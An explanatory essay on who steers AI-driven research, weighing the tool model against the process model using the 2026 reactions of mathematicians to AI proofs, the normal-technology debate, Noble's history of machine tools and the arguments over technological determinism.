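# Who steers AI-driven research: AI as a tool in human hands or as a self-driving economic process

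## Two answers to the question of who steers

In AI-driven research, AI systems do a large part of the intellectual work, such as finding proofs, writing and running code, or suggesting what to try next. People disagree about who steers it. Some think AI is a tool and its users decide where research goes. Others think investment, profit and rivalry between companies determine its direction, whoever is nominally in charge. A single sentence led a group of mathematicians and an economist to take up this disagreement in public in September 2026.

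### The medallists' declaration and Cowen's reply

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that carry $1 million each. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, called that week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics. On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in the subject, published a declaration of protest, and more than 7,000 people signed it within days.

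*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and twenty-four other medallists, 2026) argues that famous problems have served as landmarks, but that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. As long as only people could solve them, a solution was good evidence that someone had understood something new, and other mathematicians then worked through the idea in talks, discussions and simplifications until it fitted into a textbook. AI breaks this connection because a system that builds on centuries of human work can now produce a solution without anyone gaining the insight. Companies still have a reason to pursue solutions, since each one demonstrates what their models can do, while mathematicians want the understanding. The medallists also describe practical harms, including hurried announcements that leave no time to isolate the new method or cite earlier work, and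 a break in the chain by which mathematicians pass ideas to one another.

In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The medallists use the word mainly for a conflict between two groups of people. At the end of their declaration, they say who can resolve this conflict. Whether AI benefits or damages mathematics, they write, will largely depend on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology".

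The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, replied the next day that there was "no actual argument for that proposition". This is a fair reading of the text. The declaration argues at length that companies and mathematicians want different things, but it never argues that particular people could make the companies behave differently. Its description of the companies even suggests the opposite, since a lab that attacks famous problems because its rivals do is responding to a race. Terence Tao, the best-known signatory, had made a similar point two days before the declaration appeared. In remarks that Howlett quotes, he said companies were "increasingly focused on the race" to build powerful autonomous AI, whatever its value to society.

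Cowen still sees humans, rather than the market or the AI, as in control, and says the main "action variable" is how well the mathematicians adapt. Mathematicians are free to give status, pay and promotions to people who fill the gaps in understanding that an AI proof leaves. Someone may also find ways to make AI produce and teach understanding, and mathematicians are best placed to lead that work. Cowen expects the companies to "act like companies" and does not look to them for help.

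Cowen therefore takes the companies' conduct as given and claims that the effect on mathematics depends on the people who hand out jobs and prestige in mathematics departments. He offers little more support for that claim than the medallists do for theirs. It is an expectation, and his examples show only that adaptation is possible.

### What AI systems now do in research

The question has become pressing because AI now does more than clerical work in research. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao still judged deep mathematical conjectures to be beyond a completely autonomous AI (*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. By his account, as summarised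 in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted every step. AI has also moved beyond pure mathematics. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced discoveries in complexity theory and quantum field theory, as well as one in harmonic analysis. Everyday use is broader and less dramatic. In OpenAI's *Science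 at the Frontier*, a survey of more than 1,800 scientists, 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

Most of this work depends on a handful of frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Their strongest models are usually proprietary, which means the labs keep them to themselves or let others use them only on the labs' terms.

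### The tool model and the process model

In the tool model, AI is an instrument, and identifiable people decide what research it does, how fast, and for what purpose. In the process model, investment, profit and rivalry determine the direction of AI-driven research, so replacing the people in charge would change little.

In the process model, people still make decisions, but decisions that go against the incentives have little effect on research across the industry. Suppose a research director thinks a slower pace would be wise, but expects that investors, staff and customers would leave for a lab that does not slow down. The director may give in to this competitive pressure. If not, the board may appoint someone who will, or the lab may fall behind and lose its influence. A feedback loop can add to the pressure. Better AI brings in more money and research effort, which in turn make AI better,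 so a lab that pauses for a year may end up more than a year behind.

The process model is a weaker thesis than technological determinism, which holds that human choices hardly alter the course of technology. Someone who accepts the process model can still think that a treaty, a tax or a large public subsidy would change the course, because each changes the incentives. They doubt that a wiser chief executive would change it under the existing incentives.

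"Self-driving" here refers to those incentives, not to machines having wills of their own. Whether an AI might pursue aims that nobody gave it is a separate problem. The distinction is easy to miss now that labs build AI agents, which plan and carry out long chains of steps without a person directing each one. Klowden and Tao note that even writing the initial prompt, the instruction that sets an AI to work, can now be largely automated. Such an agent can fit either model. If a director can choose its task, inspect its work and switch it off without endangering the lab, the agent is an instrument, however little supervision it gets in between. If switching it off would mean losing the company, the process model describes the situation better. The process model would also apply to a laboratory full of calculators that only follow instructions, if no owner could afford to leave them idle.

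Who steers is also a separate question from who should steer. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, answered Cowen by arguing that humans must steer in every field, with a qualified expert at each point where AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water. A believer in the process model could endorse this demand while doubting that anyone will meet it. Loh expects the labs either to slow down to the pace of the people able to oversee AI or to be forced to by disasters, so he does not rely on their goodwill.

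Many people hold some of each model. Klowden and Tao describe AI as "a natural evolution of human tools" and ask that its development stay centred on human needs. A few paragraphs later they compare the competition to adopt it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. They see no practical way to reverse AI's adoption. These views are compatible, because a mathematician can fully control the AI she uses and still have no say in how fast her profession adopts it. The two models conflict only when someone asks who could have changed a particular outcome.

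### Whose hands

The tool model is incomplete without an account of who holds the tool. AI companies tend to mean the user. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised to put its frontier models "in the hands of" 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at no cost. Twelve days later, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers. It opened a waiting list and announced a lottery for the first 10,000 places. Researchers who win a place decide what to ask the model, but OpenAI decided how many places to offer and which models to include.

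The lab therefore has more control than the user. A lab chooses which models to build, which to withhold, and which problems its unreleased models attempt. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematicians absorbed earlier technologies, such as the computer in the 1990s, without great trouble, but that this time "the means of production belong to someone else". No university can match the labs' computing power. In the case of the Riemann proof, Alpöge was both the user and an employee of the lab, so the proof is good evidence of what a mathematician inside a frontier lab can direct, but weaker evidence of what one outside can.

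A third possibility is that the discipline as a whole steers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called in June for collective action on AI in mathematical research. Tao has said that mathematicians "don't have to passively accept" changes from outside (*New Scientist*, quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*). Cowen's proposal would also have the discipline steer, through hiring and promotion. The economist Joshua Gans was less hopeful. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he summed up the episode as "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field" (quoted by Loh).

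But a discipline has no director, and its members do not all want the same thing. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the premise that problems are only a proxy. He writes that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and that mathematics has benefited from having both. The discipline's existing rewards also conflict with the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan points out that departments have long counted papers and citations. It would be strange, he argues, to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. If Doğan is right,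 the discipline could in principle choose its own direction, but in practice its habit of rewarding output makes that difficult.

Governments are the remaining candidate, since they fund research and can regulate the labs. The American defence research agency DARPA, for example, funds expMath, a programme that Collas describes as aiming to accelerate pure mathematics. Klowden and Tao doubt that regulation would do much good at this stage. They expect strict rules to mostly shut down beneficial uses, such as scientific research, and leave the wasteful and malicious ones in place.

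The question of who steers can have different answers for different people. If a lab solves a problem that a number theorist at a small university has been working on, it makes little difference to her whether the lab did so because its chief executive likes number theory or because its investors wanted a headline, but it matters a great deal to the chief executive.

### Four things that can be steered

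"Steering research" covers at least four activities, and control over one does not bring control over the rest.

The research agenda is the set of questions that research takes up, as distinct from how fast it answers them. Part of the present agenda predates the AI now working on it. Gans observes that mathematicians chose the Millennium problems in 2000, offered prize money for solving them and never excluded computers. He therefore finds it "hardly surprising" that engineers who judge their work by benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI systems compete, tried to solve them. Setting an agenda also means deciding which concepts are worth defining. Collas wrote in August 2026 that no AI system yet made that choice, but that nothing known rules it out.

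A lab can freely choose its research questions and still have no choice about the pace of its work, if slowing down would let rivals overtake it.

Release covers which results become public, when, and in what form. OpenAI described the manuscripts for its October discoveries as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to advise on publication. The experts recommended a different strategy for each of the three. Release also determines who can check a claim. Nobody outside the company can verify a proof before it is published, but afterward, as Collas notes, anyone can do so without the company's permission or computers, an advantage most sciences lack.

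Stopping means ending a line of research, temporarily or permanently. Unlike proceeding very slowly, it requires that nobody else carry on. Klowden and Tao cite stem cell research as a technology that developed slowly enough for the ethical debate to come before wide use. They think it is already too late for that with AI.

### The replacement test

The replacement test for who steers is whether the outcome would have differed, and for how long, if one decision-maker had chosen differently. Pointing to a person who made a decision does not settle the question, because people make decisions all the time under both models.

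In an invented case, the research director of Lab A decides on 10 January 2027 not to set the lab's best model to work on a famous open problem, because the specialists in that area have asked for more time. The lab's engineers had expected the run to take a month, so a solution would have appeared around 10 February. Lab B publishes a solution on 10 May.

The director's choice delayed the solution by three months, from 10 February to 10 May. Whether that counts as steering depends on the outcome in question and the period over which a difference matters. The problem would have been solved during 2027 either way, so by that measure the case supports the process model. But the director's choice decided whether a doctoral student would finish a thesis on the problem in April, before any machine solved it. It also determined which lab got the credit, and may have determined whether the proof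 came with a readable explanation.

Two things complicate the example. First, Lab B may react to the refusal. It might hurry because the prize is still open, or hold back because a custom of asking the specialists first has begun to form. If it holds back for that reason, one director has changed the whole industry's course. Second, the size of the decision-maker matters. A legislature that forbids all labs to attempt the problem is also one decision-maker, and its choice could pass the test even if no director's would, so the process model could be true of companies but false of governments.

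Nobody can rerun history, so in practice the test relies on indirect evidence: how soon rivals reach the same result, what happened when a lab held back, and what changed when its leadership changed. The Navier–Stokes problem offers a rough example. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. That was 73 days after OpenAI's announcement. A refusal by OpenAI could have delayed a solution by much more than those ten weeks, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had that time to learn from OpenAI's result, which may have helped them or spurred them on.

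### What each model predicts

Applied to the four activities, the test gives each model something definite to be wrong about.

| | Tool model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Labs with similar finances but different leaders take up different questions. A new leader, or a persuasive request from scientists, changes the list. | Labs converge on questions that bring publicity, revenue or better models, whatever their leaders' tastes. |
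| Pace | A lab can choose to go slower than its rivals and keep its position. | Pace follows money, computing power and the progress of rivals. A lab that slows down alone loses ground, and the field as a whole barely slows. |
| Release | Labs keep to different publication policies for years and revise them in response to argument. | Labs publish early when credit is at stake and keep results secret when secrecy pays more. |
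| Stopping | A decision to stop holds, and the work stays undone. | One lab's stop is short, or others fill the gap. Only a stop that binds all the main competitors lasts. |

The two models are easiest to tell apart when one lab abandons a line of research that others could profitably continue, because the work either resumes elsewhere, as the process model predicts, or it doesn't. Decisions about release are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's consultation of outside experts in October fits both models equally well. The company changed its practice after mathematicians complained, which fits the tool model, but a company that wants scientists to buy its products and vouch for its results also has a commercial reason to keep their goodwill. The consultation required little sacrifice from OpenAI, so a stronger test would be a case in which the experts advised a long delay while a rival was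 close to publishing the same result.

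## Arguments that people remain in charge

The best-known case for the tool model is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, before AI had begun to solve major open problems. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They expect AI to change society as those did, through the people and institutions that take it up, and they reject the idea that AI is a new species that determines its own future.

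### Slow adoption and the room it leaves

The argument begins with how technologies spread. Someone invents a method, such as the large language model, and someone builds a product on it, such as the code editor with AI built in that Narayanan's slides on AI as normal technology give as an example. Individuals then start to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it last. Each step limits how fast this can happen, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if models improve quickly. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight without those people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

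Slow adoption lets people keep more control because AI helps or harms people only when someone puts it to use. In a hospital, using it depends on decisions by doctors, managers and regulators, who all have to consider liability law. An AI cannot remove these limits by improving its own design, because they are not part of that design. People can therefore shape the outcome at many points, however capable the models become.

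Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A model that can reason better than any chemist has no laboratory, budget or legal standing until someone provides them, and a chemist who uses the model becomes more powerful too. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

Human control of AI can take many forms. At one extreme, developers try to give a model the right aims, which researchers call alignment, and then leave safety decisions to it. At the other, a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from either and favor methods in between, such as audits, continuous monitoring, fail-safes that shut a system down, and permissions limited to what its task requires. In their guide, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

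They reject requiring human approval for every action because, they argue, either the person would end up approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor without such checks would win. This argument is awkward for the tool model, because if competition can drive out one form of control, it might also drive out audits that cost money or delay a product. To address arms races, they propose sector-by-sector regulation, which a believer in the process model could also accept.

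Limits on the speed of adoption give people time to act, but adoption can also be slow without anyone being in control. One example in the guide is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. It is hard to name anyone who chose this outcome, and such delays can last for decades because nobody is able to end them.

### The authors and their critics since the proofs of 2026

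Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects, not slow progress in capability. On that reading, the proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is not evidence for or against their thesis. Only the effects that follow such a proof could show the thesis to be wrong.

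They have since given more prominence to one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research so that each generation of models builds a better one. In 2025 they argued that obstacles outside the models would stop this from producing a superintelligence, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) included the exception in his opening claim that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also urged his audience to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI, and warned of a political backlash if they "simply roll over". His appeal assumes that researchers can set such boundaries, but he probably wouldn't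 have needed to make it if they were already doing so.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit organisation to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap in performance between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to check, so AI's success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how well it will do in other research.

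Kapoor and colleagues attribute "technological determinism" both to AI executives who expect a century of progress within a few years and to industry critics who see slowing the models as the main protection. They argue that both groups overlook decisions that people still have to make. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the bottleneck, someone has to decide whether to redesign the trials.

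Critics question whether those decisions will stay with people. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and asks what they will move to when machines take over mental work too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. He thinks it can, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train the next model on the recordings.

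If theahura is right, AI could also do the auditing and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become human work. But being able to do this work would not give AI the authority to do it. A law can require a doctor's signature on a prescription even when software prescribes better than the doctor. The critics' case is therefore strongest where no such law exists and where an organisation that keeps people involved in decisions is outcompeted by one that does not.

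### A proof needs no factory

Mathematics is a hard test of the diffusion argument because few of the usual barriers apply. A new drug has to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval, whereas a proof only has to be correct, which Lean can establish without a human reader. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for their models. People then prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model.

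Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted Astra then, because the company had not released it. But once a correct solution is public, the problem is solved for every mathematician, including those who refuse to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can still maintain that effects come from deployment, but only if a lab's private use of its own model counts as deployment. In that case the lab has the leverage, and the many users, employers and regulators act too late to affect whether the problem stays open.

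Those who think people remain in charge could argue that solving a problem has little effect on society until someone uses the result. In July, an Anthropic employee used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial functions that had been open since 1939. He did it while watching the World Cup final, according to IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*. No bank or power station had to change anything the next day. Mathematicians, whose finished product is a theorem, had less time to adjust, as the title of Roytburg's 21 July article, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026), suggests.

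The later stages of diffusion slow change, even in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of MIT's mathematics department, write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. But they expect changes in the profession to lag because of high costs, restricted access and institutional inertia. Universities change their teaching slowly, and many endowments can pay only for academic mathematics. Universities are responsible for the inertia, but the companies that sell the models largely control cost and access, and could remove those two barriers whenever it suited them.

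Etingof and Gerovitch do not think the delay amounts to control. They write that much of the development follows the business interests of large companies and that "there is no button to opt out". They think mathematicians can influence the process but are unlikely to stop it or even slow it substantially. They do think mathematicians can decide how their profession works. Departments could base hiring on talks, discussion and oral examination instead of treating papers as decisive, and mathematicians could use AI to repair and formalise the existing literature.

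The diffusion argument therefore holds for hiring and teaching, which depend on slow institutions, but not for which famous problems get chosen or when they are solved. A further difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists scientific research among the fields where competition is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed an arms race without benefiting society. Scientists in such a race may adopt AI slowly and still have no say in where the race leads.

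### Judgement as the scarce input

Some economists attribute human control to a scarce skill, judgement, rather than to slow institutions. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, describe research as a chain of searches. Scientists look for a question, then for an idea that might answer it, then for a design that puts the idea into practice, and finally they test the design. Each search covers a vast number of combinations, and AI is good at predicting which ones will work where data are plentiful, as when AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The economists assume that people keep an advantage where data are sparse, because the work there depends on judgement.

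By judgement they mean the ability to recognise what a situation, real or merely possible, means in practice and for people's values. It includes sensitivity to context, the weighing of conflicting aims, and hunches about causes. Their model of scientific output is

Ȧ = ω · A · S, with ω = α · β · γ · δ

where Ȧ is the rate at which new ideas arrive, A is the existing stock of ideas, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. The four factors of ω are productivity in generating questions (α), ideas (β) and designs (γ), and in testing (δ).

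Because the four factors multiply, an improvement at one stage makes improvements at the others more valuable. Suppose all four start at 1, and AI then raises design and testing to 10 each, so ω rises from 1 to 100. A scientist with a better sense of which questions matter then raises α from 1 to 1.2. Before AI, that would have added 0.2 to ω. Now it adds 20, because the same 20% gain applies to a much larger output. For the same reason, a poor choice of question now loses more output.

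Evidence from mathematics in the summer of 2026 was consistent with Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that judgement was still scarce. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *The month AI conquered math* (2026), said after the August results that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or "posing interesting new conjectures". But his remark describes one model in one month, and Agrawal and colleagues make their assumption only for a period of about ten years. They do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire human-level judgement.

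The formula does not require α to be human. If an AI chooses questions better than people do, the multiplication that made human judgement valuable makes the AI's judgement valuable instead, and a lab that insists on human choices gives up much of its output. People could still keep the right to decide, as a patient may refuse an operation that the surgeon recommends. Their position would then depend on law, ownership and custom, and keeping it would mean giving up more output as the AI's choices improved.

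Even if people keep their advantage, they may be needed without being in charge. A scarce specialist can ask for a high salary and still work on whatever the employer orders. If the economists are right, scientists with good judgement will be well paid, but whether they also set the agenda depends on who employs them and how easily they can leave.

### Noble's machine tools

The American historian David Noble studied machinists, who had this kind of scarce skill. His *Forces of Production* (1984) examines how the machine tools that cut metal parts came to run automatically after the Second World War. Engineers had two designs. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then played the tape back to make copies. With numerical control, programmers away from the shop floor described the part in numbers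 and turned the description into instructions for the machine.

Record-playback left the programming to the machinist. General Electric had a working system in the 1940s, but industry adopted numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with US Air Force money. Noble argued that industry chose numerical control for reasons other than technical merit. Managers wanted to take control of the work from machinists, who were often union members, and many engineers preferred a method based on mathematics to one based on manual skill. The Air Force then paid for its contractors to install the new machines, so they did not have to show that the machines were worth the price.

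Numerical control could cut complicated curved surfaces for aircraft that a machinist could hardly produce by guiding the machine by hand. Noble's case is stronger for the simpler parts that made up most metalworking, which record-playback could also have made.

Noble's history is good evidence against technological determinism, because two designs worked and people chose between them. It is weaker evidence for the tool model. If one manager at General Electric had championed record-playback, managers at other firms would still have had the same reasons to prefer numerical control, and the Air Force would still have paid for it. The Air Force could probably have changed the outcome by funding record-playback instead. By the replacement test, then, a very large customer steered the outcome and individual managers mostly did not. The managers also wanted authority over their workers, and the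 Air Force wanted better aircraft, so profit does not fully explain the result.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, make a similar distinction for AI. In their view, gaps in political and economic systems that predate AI are the main influence on how people develop and use it. They conclude that society needs structural change, a conclusion that would make little sense if the technology had only one possible course. Like Noble, they leave room for choice, but they place it in institutions.

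AI developers face a choice like the one between the two machine tools, since they can build systems that assist scientists or systems that replace them. Agrawal and colleagues note a concern that benchmarks favour replacement, possibly because tests of how well a system helps a person are harder to design. Labs that compete on such benchmarks could drift towards replacing scientists without anyone deciding to do so.

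### A test for human-led research

If AI comes to have better judgement than people, the case for human control needs a different basis. Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University, propose one in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). They assume that AI does the main work of science faster, more accurately and with less bias than people do. They argue that people should lead research anyway, because one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding that serves human ends.

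One proposed test for handing a research task to AI has two parts. Human understanding requires that the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims without the AI, and keeps the skills to do so. Human direction requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Under this test, a proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked but nobody can explain is "verified" but not yet "understood". A treatment that works in clinical trials can also go into use as "verified" while researchers find out why it works.

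Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should choose research questions even if an AI that knew human values perfectly could choose them better than any committee. They compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think research priorities get their authority in the same way. They admit that scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so the analogy describes an ideal more than current practice.

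Heidari and Mohseni disclose in detail how they used AI to write their paper, which makes it a good case for trying out their two-part test. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline, the recommendations and the first draft without AI. Claude then recommended building the argument on a single principle, identified four of the main objections, suggested wording for the test and drafted several passages. A review by ChatGPT led Mohseni to propose one of the grounds for human direction.

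The paper passes the test for understanding, at least as far as its claims go. It consists of arguments in ordinary prose, and Heidari presented them to colleagues, whose questions prompted revisions. A single project cannot show whether the next generation of researchers will still learn to write such a paper unaided. The paper also passes the test for direction, but only because that test requires a named person to endorse the idea for reasons they can state and to have had real authority to reject it, regardless of where the idea came from. Heidari and Mohseni chose that standard because nobody can observe who thought of something first. A reader who believes that whoever frames a question also directs the research would give a more mixed verdict.

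Passing the test shows only that two people controlled one paper. Every project in a field could pass while the field drifted towards the questions that a few companies' models handle well, a risk Heidari and Mohseni raise themselves. They also acknowledge that the norms of science do not bind those companies in the same way, and that following their own recommendations is not enough to preserve human understanding and direction.

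Their argument is about what people should do, so someone who believes the process model could accept all of it and still predict that competition will stop people from doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor make both kinds of claim, and in the guide they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Evidence that people are losing control would count against the prediction but make the prescription more urgent. Heidari and Mohseni predict a strong pull towards using AI and doubt that anyone could enforce a rule against using it in private, so they do not expect good intentions to be enough. They would rather change what universities and funders reward, with oral examinations that test what a student can do without AI, grants for explaining results that AI has found, and support for publicly governed models.

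## Arguments that markets and rivalry set the course

The theoretical argument for the process model is that people who turn down an advantage lose out to rivals who take it. This generalizes Heidari and Mohseni's doubt about good intentions. Some writers go further and conclude that technology has only one possible course, but the more modest versions of the argument are easier to defend.

### A course already fixed

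In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest claim, that physical limits and economic incentives will lead people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. This is technological determinism, a stronger claim than the process model. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy.

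Barnett and colleagues begin their argument with how inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention follows quickly, often from more than one inventor. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues think large language models fit the pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

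Societies with no contact also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army in a civilisation that had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Proponents also argue from incentives. They accept that a society can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. They expect AI to give such an advantage, especially when it replaces workers rather than assisting them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that companies will eventually build the replacements, and that the only choice left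 is whether to speed this up.

Drago replied three weeks later in *Technocalvinism*, a title that refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago denies that societies always adopt the efficient solution. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but moved goods without carts, and the Incas loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them. Some historians attribute the absence of carts in Mexico to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. He also cites Roman concrete, because builders lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years.

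These cases are evidence against a fixed order and timetable. They are weaker evidence against a fixed destination, because carts did reach Mexico and engineers eventually worked out the concrete. Drago anticipates this answer and calls it unfalsifiable, since no delay would be long enough to refute it. He makes the same objection to the premise about advantage, because a determinist can always say that an unbuilt technology was never decisive. Someone could test the premise by estimating a technology's advantage beforehand and then waiting to see whether it is built. Barnett and colleagues do this to some extent when they set aside human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive, which commits them to a prediction about technologies whose benefits arrive sooner.

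Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power before either could compete with fossil fuels, and costs fell as production grew. A determinist would have to say that this money only sped up a shift that was coming anyway. The case is easier to explain under the process model, because subsidies changed the incentives and the industry followed them.

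Mechanize and Drago both have a commercial interest in this dispute, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Mechanize develops virtual work environments, according to the launch announcement quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks the company needs scarce engineers to believe that refusing would be pointless. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models aligned to individual users, and he needs engineers to believe the opposite.

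A stronger objection is that nobody needs to work for an outcome that is certain to happen. Barnett and colleagues can reply that they want it sooner, because they expect automated research to produce cures for people who are alive today. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that their employees have some control over the pace, so their determinism applies only to the direction of technology.

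### What a simultaneous invention proves

If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult was about to find the same process. Under the replacement test, neither man's choice much affected when the process appeared. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

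But Hall and Héroult worked under the same conditions. Both had access to the same published chemistry, and generators had recently made large electric currents affordable. Their near tie shows that either inventor was replaceable, but not what would have happened if electricity had been more expensive or there had been no market for aluminum.

A simple calculation separates these two questions. Suppose that n labs are working on a problem independently, and that each has the same constant chance r per year of solving it. The average wait for a solution is

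T = 1 / (n · r)

With ten labs and r = 0.2, the average wait is half a year. If one lab withdraws, the wait rises to 1/(9 × 0.2), or about 0.56 years, which is about twenty days longer. With only two labs, the average wait is two and a half years, and the withdrawal of one doubles it to five. If all ten labs stay but their investors lose interest and each lab's chance falls by half, the wait doubles from six months to a year. In a crowded field, whoever controls the funding can therefore change the date much more than any single lab can.

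Simultaneous inventions are evidence that n was large, but they provide little evidence of how it became large. In AI, that took deliberate decisions. Drago points out that Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Both decisions brought more people and money into the field.

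The historical record is also biased, because historians can count the inventions that two people made independently but not the ones that nobody made when they became possible. The seatbelt may be an example of a delayed invention. People could have used it in carriages long before anyone built a car, and no missing prerequisite explains the delay.

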